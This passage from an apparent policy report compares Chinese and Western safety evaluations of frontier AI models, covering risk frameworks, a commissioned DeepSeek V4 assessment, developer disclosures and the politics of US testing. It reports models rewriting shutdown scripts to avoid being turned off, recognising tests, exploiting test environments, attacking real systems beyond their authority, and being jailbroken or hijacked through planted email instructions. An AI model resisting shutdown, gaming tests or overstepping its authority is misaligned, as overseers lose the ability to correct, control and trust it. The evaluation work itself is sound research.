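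University groups do much of the remaining research. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. But EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) points out that donation figures don't show how much money reaches independent researchers.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's coloured zones

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab published results for 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Eight of the models were Chinese (two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba's Qwen family), nine were American and one was French. The lab had written the underlying framework with Concordia, so the two groups' ideas about risk aren't fully independent.

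For each kind of harm, the researchers consider where a model would run, who or what would pose the threat, and which abilities the harm would require. They then draw a yellow line as an early warning, based on a concrete scenario that could lead to disaster, and a red line at an outcome they consider intolerable.

A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or use until the risk is low enough.

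| Risk area | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Capture-the-flag puzzles, and getting from a flaw to a working exploit | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Whether a model appears to pursue its assigned goal while secretly pursuing another | All green |
| Self-replication | Setting up a complete working copy on other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
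| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, and deliberately doing badly on tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory procedures, hazardous knowledge, and refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone given |

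No model crossed a red line. In hacking, DeepSeek's V3-0324 and R1-0528 and all six Qwen models also stayed below the yellow line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for deception and self-replication, but the laboratory doesn't name them in its overall findings. Of the eight reasoning models tested, four were Chinese (R1-0528 and three from Qwen) and four were American.

The zones are too broad for comparing countries, since OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 were also in the green zone for hacking. The laboratory's general ability scores allow a better comparison. R1-0528 and o4-mini both scored 86.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but on GAIA, which tests agents, R1-0528 scored 50% and o4-mini 61%. CAISI and METR similarly found Chinese models close to American ones in mathematics and further behind on long tasks.

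It's also hard to see how the yellow zone's controlled release could apply to open-weight models. Only five of the 18 models were closed, so if most were yellow for persuasion, at least five open models needed controls under the laboratory's own standard that nobody could apply any longer.

The green results are reassuring only if the thresholds are set correctly, and the laboratory helped set them. It was more cautious about biology and chemistry, where it said it would need detailed threat modelling before claiming more. It also found that safety scores for cyberattack, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newer models.

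Shanghai AI Lab updated the work in February 2026 with version 1.5, which covers cyberattack, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The researchers made the hacking scenarios more complex and tested whether newly released models could persuade other models. They also studied "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and tested ways to reduce each risk.

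Version 1.5 leaves out biology and chemistry, the areas where the laboratory had been least certain. The omission is unfortunate because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 now score higher on virology questions than R1 did. The 2025 green rating for hacking is also out of date because it predates GLM-5.3 by a year.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 leading developers in China and elsewhere. The platform covers cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Concordia summarised its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*.

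The platform gives models a capability score, based on tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, and a safety score, based on tests of refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and honesty. It combines the two into a Risk Index, which is highest for models that are both capable and poorly safeguarded. A highly capable model that refuses reliably can therefore have a lower Risk Index than a less capable one that answers everything.

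Concordia also lists the models with the worst combinations of the two scores, which it calls the "Risk Pareto Frontier". For example, a model that scores 80 for capability and 50 for safety is on the list unless another model scores above 80 for capability and below 50 for safety. Most models on the list were reasoning models, because reasoning had greatly raised capability but left safety about the same.

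OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families had low risk indices in every domain throughout the year. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and the Chinese developer MiniMax rose early and then fell in cyberattack, biology and chemistry. The index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. But the sharp rise in loss-of-control risk came from an American family, xAI's Grok, so the results don't divide neatly by country.

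Over the year, the highest recorded index rose by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

A falling index for Qwen may mean less risk from casual users but not from determined attackers, who can remove an open model's refusals.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. Forty percent of the models refused more than four-fifths of the harmful biology prompts in SciKnowEval, but only 15% refused that large a share in SOSBench-Bio. A model's biology safety score could therefore change considerably if Concordia weighted the two benchmarks differently.

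Concordia's best score on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, was 40%, which is hard to reconcile with CAISI's results. CAISI had measured 40% for DeepSeek V3.1 but 74% for GPT-5, which Concordia included in at least its biology tests. Concordia may not have run GPT-5 on Cybench, or it may have used a weaker agent program or a smaller budget than CAISI. If a weak set-up lowered the best models' scores most, the platform would understate the gap in hacking ability between Chinese and American models.

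The platform's results became more alarming during 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In May, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and reported on 12 August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

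A severalfold rise is far larger than anything in the first report. Changes to the tests or scoring in version 2.0 may account for some of it, since the report came less than a month after the launch. But leading models had become much better at hacking since the spring, so a large real increase is plausible.

### The test that DeepSeek commissioned

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the most detailed recent Chinese test of a single model. It compares the August version of V4 Pro with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was unusual for a Chinese developer to commission such an assessment. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of leading Chinese companies' releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

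DeepSeek agreed in advance to a fee that didn't depend on the results, and it didn't review, change or veto the findings. These are good terms, although a tester that hopes for more commissions still has some reason to soften its criticism. Several of the published findings are unflattering to DeepSeek.

Concordia found that V4's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five domains: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. V4 could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. In biology, it beat human baselines on selected benchmarks, and it might make it easier to fix failed laboratory procedures or interpret DNA and protein sequences. It had extensive knowledge of chemistry but wasn't the strongest model in the comparison. Its attempts at hidden manipulation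 were easier to spot than the April version's.

V4's safeguards were weaker than its ordinary behaviour suggested. When Concordia used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding external guardrails raised scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With these guardrails, V4 was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but a downloaded copy does not include them.

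In the most striking result, V4 rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. But Concordia warns that V4 often recognised this benchmark as a test. It may have resisted because the scenario seemed fictional, or behaved better than usual because it seemed to be monitored. The 40% is therefore a poor estimate of how often V4 would resist a real shutdown.

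By June, Chinese models recognised tests nearly as often as American ones, according to Chow. Concordia checked its logs for test recognition, refusals that could lower capability scores, and cheating. It found that models had some tendency to look up answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, much as Kimi K3 had done in Frontier Security's poorly isolated sandbox.

Concordia tested V4 only through a programming interface, without examining the model's internal workings. The results don't show what V4 would do if someone retrained the weights for hacking or weapons work.

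### CAICT and the universities

CAICT tests products from more companies than it publicly names. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes CAICT's July 2025 assessment of 15 coding models, two from DeepSeek, nine from Qwen and four from Zhipu's GLM family. CAICT rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

Shanghai AI Laboratory had rated every model green for hacking that same month. The two results don't contradict each other, because the laboratory tested whether models could attack computers, while CAICT assessed how safe and secure coding models were.

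CAICT anonymises most of its results. For example, it reported that "a domestic reasoning large model" produced harmful content 200% more often under attack. A buyer can't tell from this which company's model to avoid, or whether the rate tripled from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. CAICT did name R1 after a joint test with Ant Group. The test found sensitive material in 6% of the model's reasoning, which testers would miss if they read only its final answers.

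In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. It works with the AI Industry Alliance, which brings in the developers. According to AI Safety in China, thirteen Chinese companies signed agent safety commitments that the alliance led in February. Because registration is voluntary, the companies cooperate with CAICT, but they might stop registering if it embarrassed them, which may explain the anonymity.

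In October, Hu Naying, a safety official at CAICT, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that when CAICT reproduced earlier tests, some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions. Hu didn't name the models or say whether any were Chinese. The article distinguishes downloading public test answers from breaking into a working system. Hu called for independent testing of highly autonomous models before release.

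Official testing may be moving towards a common standard. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had begun building one. The risks it is meant to address include data leaks and hallucinations, which are not dangerous capabilities in the way that helping with weapons or cyberattacks is.

Universities have been more willing to name domestic models. Peking University researchers found that random characters, or a question about "the distance between two paths in a tree", could make R1 reason without stopping. An attacker could use such prompts to tie up a company's servers. The Beihang researchers named DeepSeek in their comparison of R1's English and Chinese answers, and the Fudan group named Qwen in its self-replication study.

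A newer project, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and groups at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its tests of more than 20 leading models found widespread weaknesses, especially in agents that take risky actions on their own and in scientific uses of AI.

The groups differ in how reluctant they are to criticise Chinese companies by name. CAICT, which is closest to the ministry and depends on companies signing up, seems the most reluctant. Shanghai AI Laboratory lists the models it tested, and Concordia named DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax and Hunyuan when it described rising risks.

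### Chinese and Western results compared

The clearest overlap is on DeepSeek V4, though Western testers mostly used the April version and Concordia concentrated on the August one.

| Subject | Chinese finding | Western finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking by models from 2025 | All below Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow line | R1-0528 solved 36% of Cybench, GPT-5 74% (CAISI) |
| Complete attacks by V4 | Couldn't attack a live target alone (Concordia) | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a simulated network (UK AISI) |
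| V4's biology knowledge | Above human baselines on selected tests (Concordia) | 52% on virology questions, experts 21% (Reflection AI) |
| V4 under jailbreaks | Safety scores fell 40–65 points (Concordia) | 98–100% of attacks succeeded (Struppek and colleagues) |
| Self-replication | Most models green in 2025, V4's ability limited | Leading models struggled with the later stages (UK AISI) |

The jailbreak results are the most valuable. In September 2026 an official at China's internet regulator accused some countries of inventing model test reports to smear others' technology, according to 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). That accusation is hard to apply to V4's weakness under attack, because a test DeepSeek paid for also found it. The two measures differ, and a drop of 40 to 65 points doesn't mean every attack worked, so Concordia's result is also compatible with some improvement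 since April.

On self-replication, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. This fits Shanghai AI Laboratory's finding that only some reasoning models crossed the yellow line. It is also compatible with the Fudan group's high success rates, because those came from an easier copying task.

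Both sides also found that models' biology knowledge had become a concern before anyone could show how much it helped an attacker. UK AISI says models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions and solving laboratory problems. Concordia had found four models that beat experts at correcting biological procedures, and Shanghai AI Laboratory could not rule out that models had reached the yellow zone.

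The agreement is weaker evidence because the tests overlap. Concordia's 2025 report relied heavily on public benchmarks, several of them Western, and Shanghai AI Laboratory ran agent tests with UK AISI's Inspect software. Questions that leaked into training data would therefore inflate both sides' scores. Chinese groups have published few results from private tests comparable to CAISI's PortBench or HijackEval.

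Chinese groups cover some subjects that CAISI has left out of its tests of Chinese models, including persuasion, shutdown resistance and collusion between agents. There is little Western government evidence about Chinese models on these subjects to compare with the Chinese groups' findings.

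## What the developers publish about risk

Chinese developers publish detailed results on coding, mathematics and, recently, hacking. Until autumn 2026 they published very little about whether their models could help with weapons work, resist misuse or escape human control. Several companies then began to disclose more, though none yet does so routinely.

### The record by company

In the widest count of safety disclosures, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. According to China Economic Review, the researchers could match a published safety result to 31 specific releases, and only nine of those results were available by launch. They found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases.

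The count may make the companies' practice look worse than it is for their most important models, because so many releases in under six years must include plenty of small or specialised versions that pose little danger. But the timing is hard to excuse. People need safety results when they decide whether to use a model, and for 22 of the 31 releases the results came only after launch.

Even a published safety result may not cover dangerous capabilities. For comparison, Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the biology tests that OpenAI reported for GPT-5. They included written questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release, and problems based on real laboratory errors. OpenAI ran the final rounds on the version of the model that it released.

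Chinese technical reports have usually covered less. Z.ai's 2025 report on GLM-4.5 gave scores on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as ethics, bias and privacy. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 went further, testing whether the model would refuse requests about cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. Neither report measured how much the model could help someone who got past its refusals. The technical reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 gave no results on dangerous capabilities. There is even less public evidence about MiniMax's disclosures.

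In each part of its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI set its own findings beside any that the developer, Z.ai, had reported. It quoted Z.ai's claims about coding, but noted that Z.ai had reported no results for hacking, agent security or safeguards.

The missing results are more likely absent because Z.ai hadn't run the tests, or didn't think its customers cared about them, than because it was hiding bad news. Some would have embarrassed the company, such as GLM-5.2's willingness to build exploits and answer sensitive biology questions. But others would have made good advertising, such as the model's resistance to published hijacking attacks and jailbreaks, and a company hiding only bad news would have published those.

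### DeepSeek's paper in Nature

*Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. DeepSeek had added details about safety in response to the journal's reviewers. It tested R1 on public sets of harmful and biased requests and on its own questions in Chinese and English. It also tested the model in dozens of other languages and against jailbreaks.

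DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, about level with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with the filters on DeepSeek's hosted service. It also acknowledged that jailbreaks made harmful answers much more likely, which agrees with the results of Cisco and other outside testers. This account is franker than what most companies publish about a flagship product.

The paper did not assess R1's dangerous capabilities, and DeepSeek published no measurements of how well the model could attack a computer network, troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses or operate without supervision. For an open-weight model, such measurements matter more than tests of refusals and filters, because people who download the weights can get around both safeguards.

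DeepSeek disclosed more about how it built its models, but left gaps there too. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which cites the paper's supplement, found that DeepSeek still hadn't made clear whether it collected material such as e-books itself or took it from existing datasets.

### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai disclosed more about GLM-5.3 than it had about GLM-5.2. In August 2026 it published scores on three hacking benchmarks, with full notes on how it ran them. It also gave selected security partners early access and held back the weights for safety testing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying an open release.

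Z.ai released the weights after 11 days but has published little about what the testing found. Its model card gives no results from the safety testing, and none of the 16 benchmarks it lists measures refusals, jailbreaks or hijacking. Readers therefore can't tell which tests the partners ran or whether Z.ai changed the model because of them.

One of the 16 benchmarks, PostTrainBench, is relevant to a different danger, automated AI research, although Z.ai presents it as an ordinary measure of ability. In this test, an AI agent has to improve another model by training it further, which is part of such research. GLM-5.3 scored 39.8, slightly below the 41.8 that Z.ai gives for Anthropic's Fable 5.

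Z.ai also said that it would offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users, through a "trusted access" programme. However, according to Axios, it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute later measured exploit-building scores close to the one Z.ai had announced before the delay, so Z.ai doesn't seem to have removed much of the ability in those 11 days.

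The delay may also have covered only the larger model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had already released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's weights were still to come. Flash cheaply built an attack on Chrome in Anthropic's study. If attackers could already download Flash, withholding the larger model for a few more days protected defenders less than the announcement suggested.

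Outside tests support part of what Z.ai said about its added safeguards. The model's refusals of plainly harmful requests suggest that Z.ai trained it to reject some malicious tasks, but Anthropic's jailbreaks usually got past these refusals.

There is less evidence about the systems that Z.ai says screen requests and monitor the model's work. No provider blocked the Firefox attacks that Ament and colleagues built, but this is only weak evidence that the monitoring failed, because Z.ai says it wants to allow authorised security testing. Z.ai could resolve this uncertainty by publishing how often its filters stop known attacks and how often they block legitimate work.

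### New disclosures in autumn 2026

Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that leading Chinese companies have recently become more serious about safety. The disclosures since October support this, although they vary a lot in detail.

Moonshot gave the clearest figures. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company announced in October that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cybersecurity material from its training data and reinforcement learning exercises. K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without these changes, according to InternetUA.

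That reduction would slow an attacker but do little to stop one. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but if attempts were independent, someone who tried twice would still succeed about 96% of the time. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still better at hacking than its predecessor.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capability. That limit rises whenever another company releases a stronger model, so the rule allows more capable releases over time. But if every open-weight developer followed it, none of them would raise the limit themselves.

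Outsiders can test the version that Moonshot publishes but not the unrestricted one, so they can't check the size of the reduction. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the announcement was a launch post mostly about benchmark gains, not a technical report. Maier still found its account of the hacking tests unusually frank for a model launch. The post also included a before-and-after comparison, which Z.ai's material on GLM-5.3 lacks.

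Tencent, the owner of WeChat, went furthest, publishing an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model in November. A system card describes a model's abilities and risks. Thorbecke reports that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in one. Stan (2026) writes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI tested Hy4 before its release.

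When it launched Hy4 on 4 November, Tencent (2026) said it would release the system card and the weights within days. Early users of the hosted model therefore didn't have the card, but Tencent had promised it for about the same time as the weights, whose release was the only step it couldn't reverse. Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data.

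DeepSeek commissioned Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro rather than explaining the model's risks itself, and it didn't respond when the *South China Morning Post* asked for comment. Alibaba announced new guardrails for its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. These measures limit misuse, but outsiders learn little from them about either model.

### Promises and practice

In May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework was to explain how the company would assess severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model approached that level.

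That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for risks and be more open about them. National guidance has since moved in the same direction. Version 3.0 of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI, according to Thorbecke.

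Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline by a wide margin. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no safety framework. Mistral, a French company that also signed in Seoul, had none either. Z.ai employees did write a risk management framework with Concordia in November, but a paper by employees doesn't commit the company to stopping a release.

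It is harder to tell whether the companies kept their December 2024 promises, because the SemiAnalysis count begins in 2021 and includes many models released before the pledge. Still, the overall rate is too low for disclosure to have become normal afterward.

The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies using published evidence and survey answers. One of the experts runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The table shows their grades for the three Chinese companies and four others.

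| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | F | F | F | D- | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C- | C- | D- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | D- | D- | F | D | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | D | D | D- | D | D- |
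| Overall score (out of 4.3) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Z.ai and Alibaba scored nearly as well as OpenAI on current harms, which relies heavily on outsiders' safety benchmarks. They were furthest behind on risk assessment, which depends on what a company tests and reports about dangerous capabilities. Much of their low overall scores therefore reflects work they haven't done or haven't disclosed. The reviewers credited Alibaba for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

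The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found promising steps at some of the lower-ranked companies. All three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, were in that lower-ranked group. Seven months later, Z.ai's grade had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek's from D to F, while Alibaba's remained at D-.

The grades also reflect the institute's own priorities. For example, companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't. The gap between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 is too small to be meaningful. The index doesn't cover Moonshot or MiniMax. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before GLM-5.3 and all the autumn's disclosures, so the next edition could be quite different.

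### Why they publish so little

Chinese rules give developers strong reasons to control content and few reasons to publish about dangerous capabilities. The test regulators require before a public launch checks what a model refuses to say, and DeepSeek's tests for *Nature* had a similar emphasis. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute argue that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect this regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership. The reviewers describe a strategy for highly advanced AI that defers completely to government guidance as "complete passivity."

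The rules explain what companies test first better than they explain why companies stay quiet about the rest, since Tencent works under the same rules and published 81 pages. DeepSeek also gave *Nature*'s reviewers safety details that it hadn't disclosed when it released R1, which suggests that it will disclose more when asked by someone it needs to satisfy. Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, which could have a large effect if it requires companies to publish their results. Thorbecke thinks Beijing has its own motive to act, because autonomous machines could threaten the Communist Party's control.

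A shortage of safety staff is another possible cause, but the evidence for it is weak. The institute's reviewers credited both Z.ai and Alibaba with dedicated safety teams. Alibaba has one team working on the Qwen models and another on security across the company, and could easily afford more people. A shortage is more plausible at a startup, but startups can hire outside testers, as DeepSeek did.

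Commercial pressure probably matters more. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2, which left little time for a long programme of biology or autonomy tests. The institute's reviewers think competition is weakening safety commitments across the industry, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated from pledges to pause development. But those companies face the same competition and publish much more than Chinese developers, so pressure alone can't explain the difference.

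Some of the missing tests have probably been run privately. The report on the SemiAnalysis count acknowledges this possibility, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymizes most of its findings about risks in Chinese models. Moonshot could report a score for the unrestricted K3.1 Pro only because it had already built and run a hacking test. Z.ai says it tested GLM-5.3 for safety before releasing the weights.

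Evidence of private testing is strongest for hacking, where outsiders already know the most. It is much weaker for biology, where a result would be more valuable. If the companies have biology results, they could publish the scores without the dangerous questions, as OpenAI does, and outsiders could compare those scores with their own.

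## How politics shapes the tests and their reception

Many of the governments and companies that test Chinese models have something to gain from the results. Politics has clearly influenced which models CAISI writes about, what it measures and how officials present the results. It has had less visible effect on the measurements themselves, and several of CAISI's 2026 findings are awkward for the US government.

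### CAISI's instructions

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives CAISI two tasks concerning Chinese models. The first, under a heading about free speech, is to study how closely Chinese frontier models follow Communist Party talking points and how much they censor, and to publish the results "as appropriate". The second, under national security, covers security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors, as well as the systems' capabilities, their adoption and the state of international competition.

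The plan also directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, but that instruction doesn't mention publication. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. So CAISI does look for dangers in American models, but its published reports on Chinese models include American ones mostly for comparison.

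Testers choose Chinese models at least partly for their capabilities. UK AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they were candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking. A tester using the same criterion and ignoring nationality would also have picked two Chinese models.

Politics is easier to see in the choice of measures. CAISI's September 2025 report on DeepSeek assessed cost, adoption and Chinese Communist Party narratives alongside hacking and jailbreaks. The adoption and narrative measures come directly from the Action Plan. Adoption has some bearing on risk, since a flaw matters more in a widely used model, but a model's price is almost no evidence of whether it is dangerous. Combining all these measures in one verdict made it easy to mistake commercial findings for security findings.

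Later reports were narrower. CAISI still scored party narratives when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, but its report on V4 covered only capability and cost. Its report on GLM-5.2 covered capability, agent security and safeguards. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking.

### Presentation

In the title of its announcement of the 2025 results, CAISI said it had found "Shortcomings and Risks" in DeepSeek's models. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", said "American AI dominates" and described relying on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted".

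The report itself was more carefully worded than the announcement. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quotes CAISI's warnings that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including a model doesn't assert its superiority "on any specific task or in general". The announcement included neither warning, and the second is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's word "dominates".

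The 2026 reports have plain titles and read more like technical work. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, CAISI writes that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release and calls the model's record on safeguards and security "mixed". CAISI says in its V4 report that V4 is the most capable Chinese model it has evaluated and costs less to run than comparable models.

Even the plainer reports are somewhat selective. CAISI committed to its benchmarks for V4 in advance, but one of its charts compares the benchmarks DeepSeek chose with only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 lagged. V4 scored 74% on FrontierScience, a set of difficult science problems, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.6. The full table includes that result, but the chart omits it.

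UK AISI and CAISI describe their joint test of Kimi K3 with the most restraint. They call the results preliminary, explain why K3's overall score is uncertain and list the ways in which their simulated network is easier than a real one. British involvement can't explain the whole change in tone, because CAISI had already published its V4 and GLM-5.2 reports alone. Lutnick's tone changed less. He responded to the K3 results by posting that the United States continued to lead in frontier AI.

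Two news outlets reported the same K3 test accurately but drew opposite lessons from it. TechInformed put the model's one completed network attack in its headline. Under the headline *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) wrote in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* that the results challenged Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models.

### The case against CAISI

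Hartford, the software developer, wrote the most detailed attack on the 2025 report, calling it "a political hit piece disguised as science". He makes uncensored models, so he has an interest of his own, but that doesn't make his arguments wrong.

Hartford complains that CAISI left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, and so blamed DeepSeek for a weakness that open models share. He is partly mistaken, because CAISI's American group included the open-weight gpt-oss. He calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figures, and the American group's low average is evidence against this. Still, one open American model is too few for a strong comparison. Nvidia's open models later did badly on biology refusals and agent hijacking too, which gives his complaint some support.

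He also objects that CAISI never tested American models for American bias. The Action Plan called only for tests of bias toward the Communist Party. His criticism of the narrative test is fair, because CAISI can show that DeepSeek repeats Beijing's positions more often than American models do, but not that DeepSeek is more biased toward the Chinese government than American models are toward the US government.

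Hartford's strongest point is that the report offers no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the weights. The Action Plan had specifically asked CAISI to consider backdoors, so the lack of any such finding deserved more attention than it got. But his suggestion that users can test the threat by running DeepSeek locally and watching the network for outgoing data overlooks agent hijacking, which CAISI did test. A downloaded model sends nothing by itself, but an agent built on it can send out a user's files if someone plants the right instruction in an email.

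For the same reason, he is only partly right that the report confuses DeepSeek's app with its downloadable weights. Lutnick blurs the two when he warns about "foreign AI," but CAISI's tests avoid this confusion because, as TechRepublic notes, CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service.

His last complaint is that outsiders cannot check secret benchmarks. CAISI defends the secrecy by citing the risk of contamination, which is a stronger reason for capability tests than for security tests. Outsiders can run ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and Japan's AI Safety Institute has run ExploitBench. But CAISI's hijacking test and both its sets of dangerous questions for GLM-5.2 are private, so the kind of CAISI finding that people quote most is the hardest to reproduce.

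In the CNAS report *Red Lines*, Remler sees the opposite double standard, in which Western researchers and regulators focus on American developers and give Chinese ones "a free pass".

### Did an American model really cost 35% less?

CAISI said in its 2025 announcement that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. It based this on one American model, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 to perform at a similar level on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* identifies that model as GPT-5 mini.

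Hartford describes this as a claim about price per token, with no method behind it. But Daily Security Review reports that CAISI compared the full cost of completing the tasks, explained why it paired V3.1 with a smaller American model, and acknowledged the limits of the comparison.

CAISI's general statement went beyond its evidence. GPT-5 mini's lower cost shows that V3.1 wasn't the cheapest model at its level, but not that American models are usually cheaper. The cost figure then changed as others repeated it. MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more, but if GPT-5 mini costs 35% less, DeepSeek costs about 54% more (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54).

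CAISI explained its method more fully for V4. It started with American models and removed any that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This is a sensible way to find V4's closest American competitor on price, but it can't show what American models cost in general because it excludes the expensive ones.

V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The range is wide partly because the two companies price tokens differently.

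| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input already stored from an earlier step | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

If both models use the same number of tokens, a short job with 50,000 tokens of new input and 5,000 of output would cost about 10 cents with V4 and 6 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. If an agent also reread a million stored tokens and wrote 20,000 tokens instead of 5,000, the job would cost about 17 cents with V4 and 20 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. These estimates don't show what a company would pay to run V4 on its own hardware.

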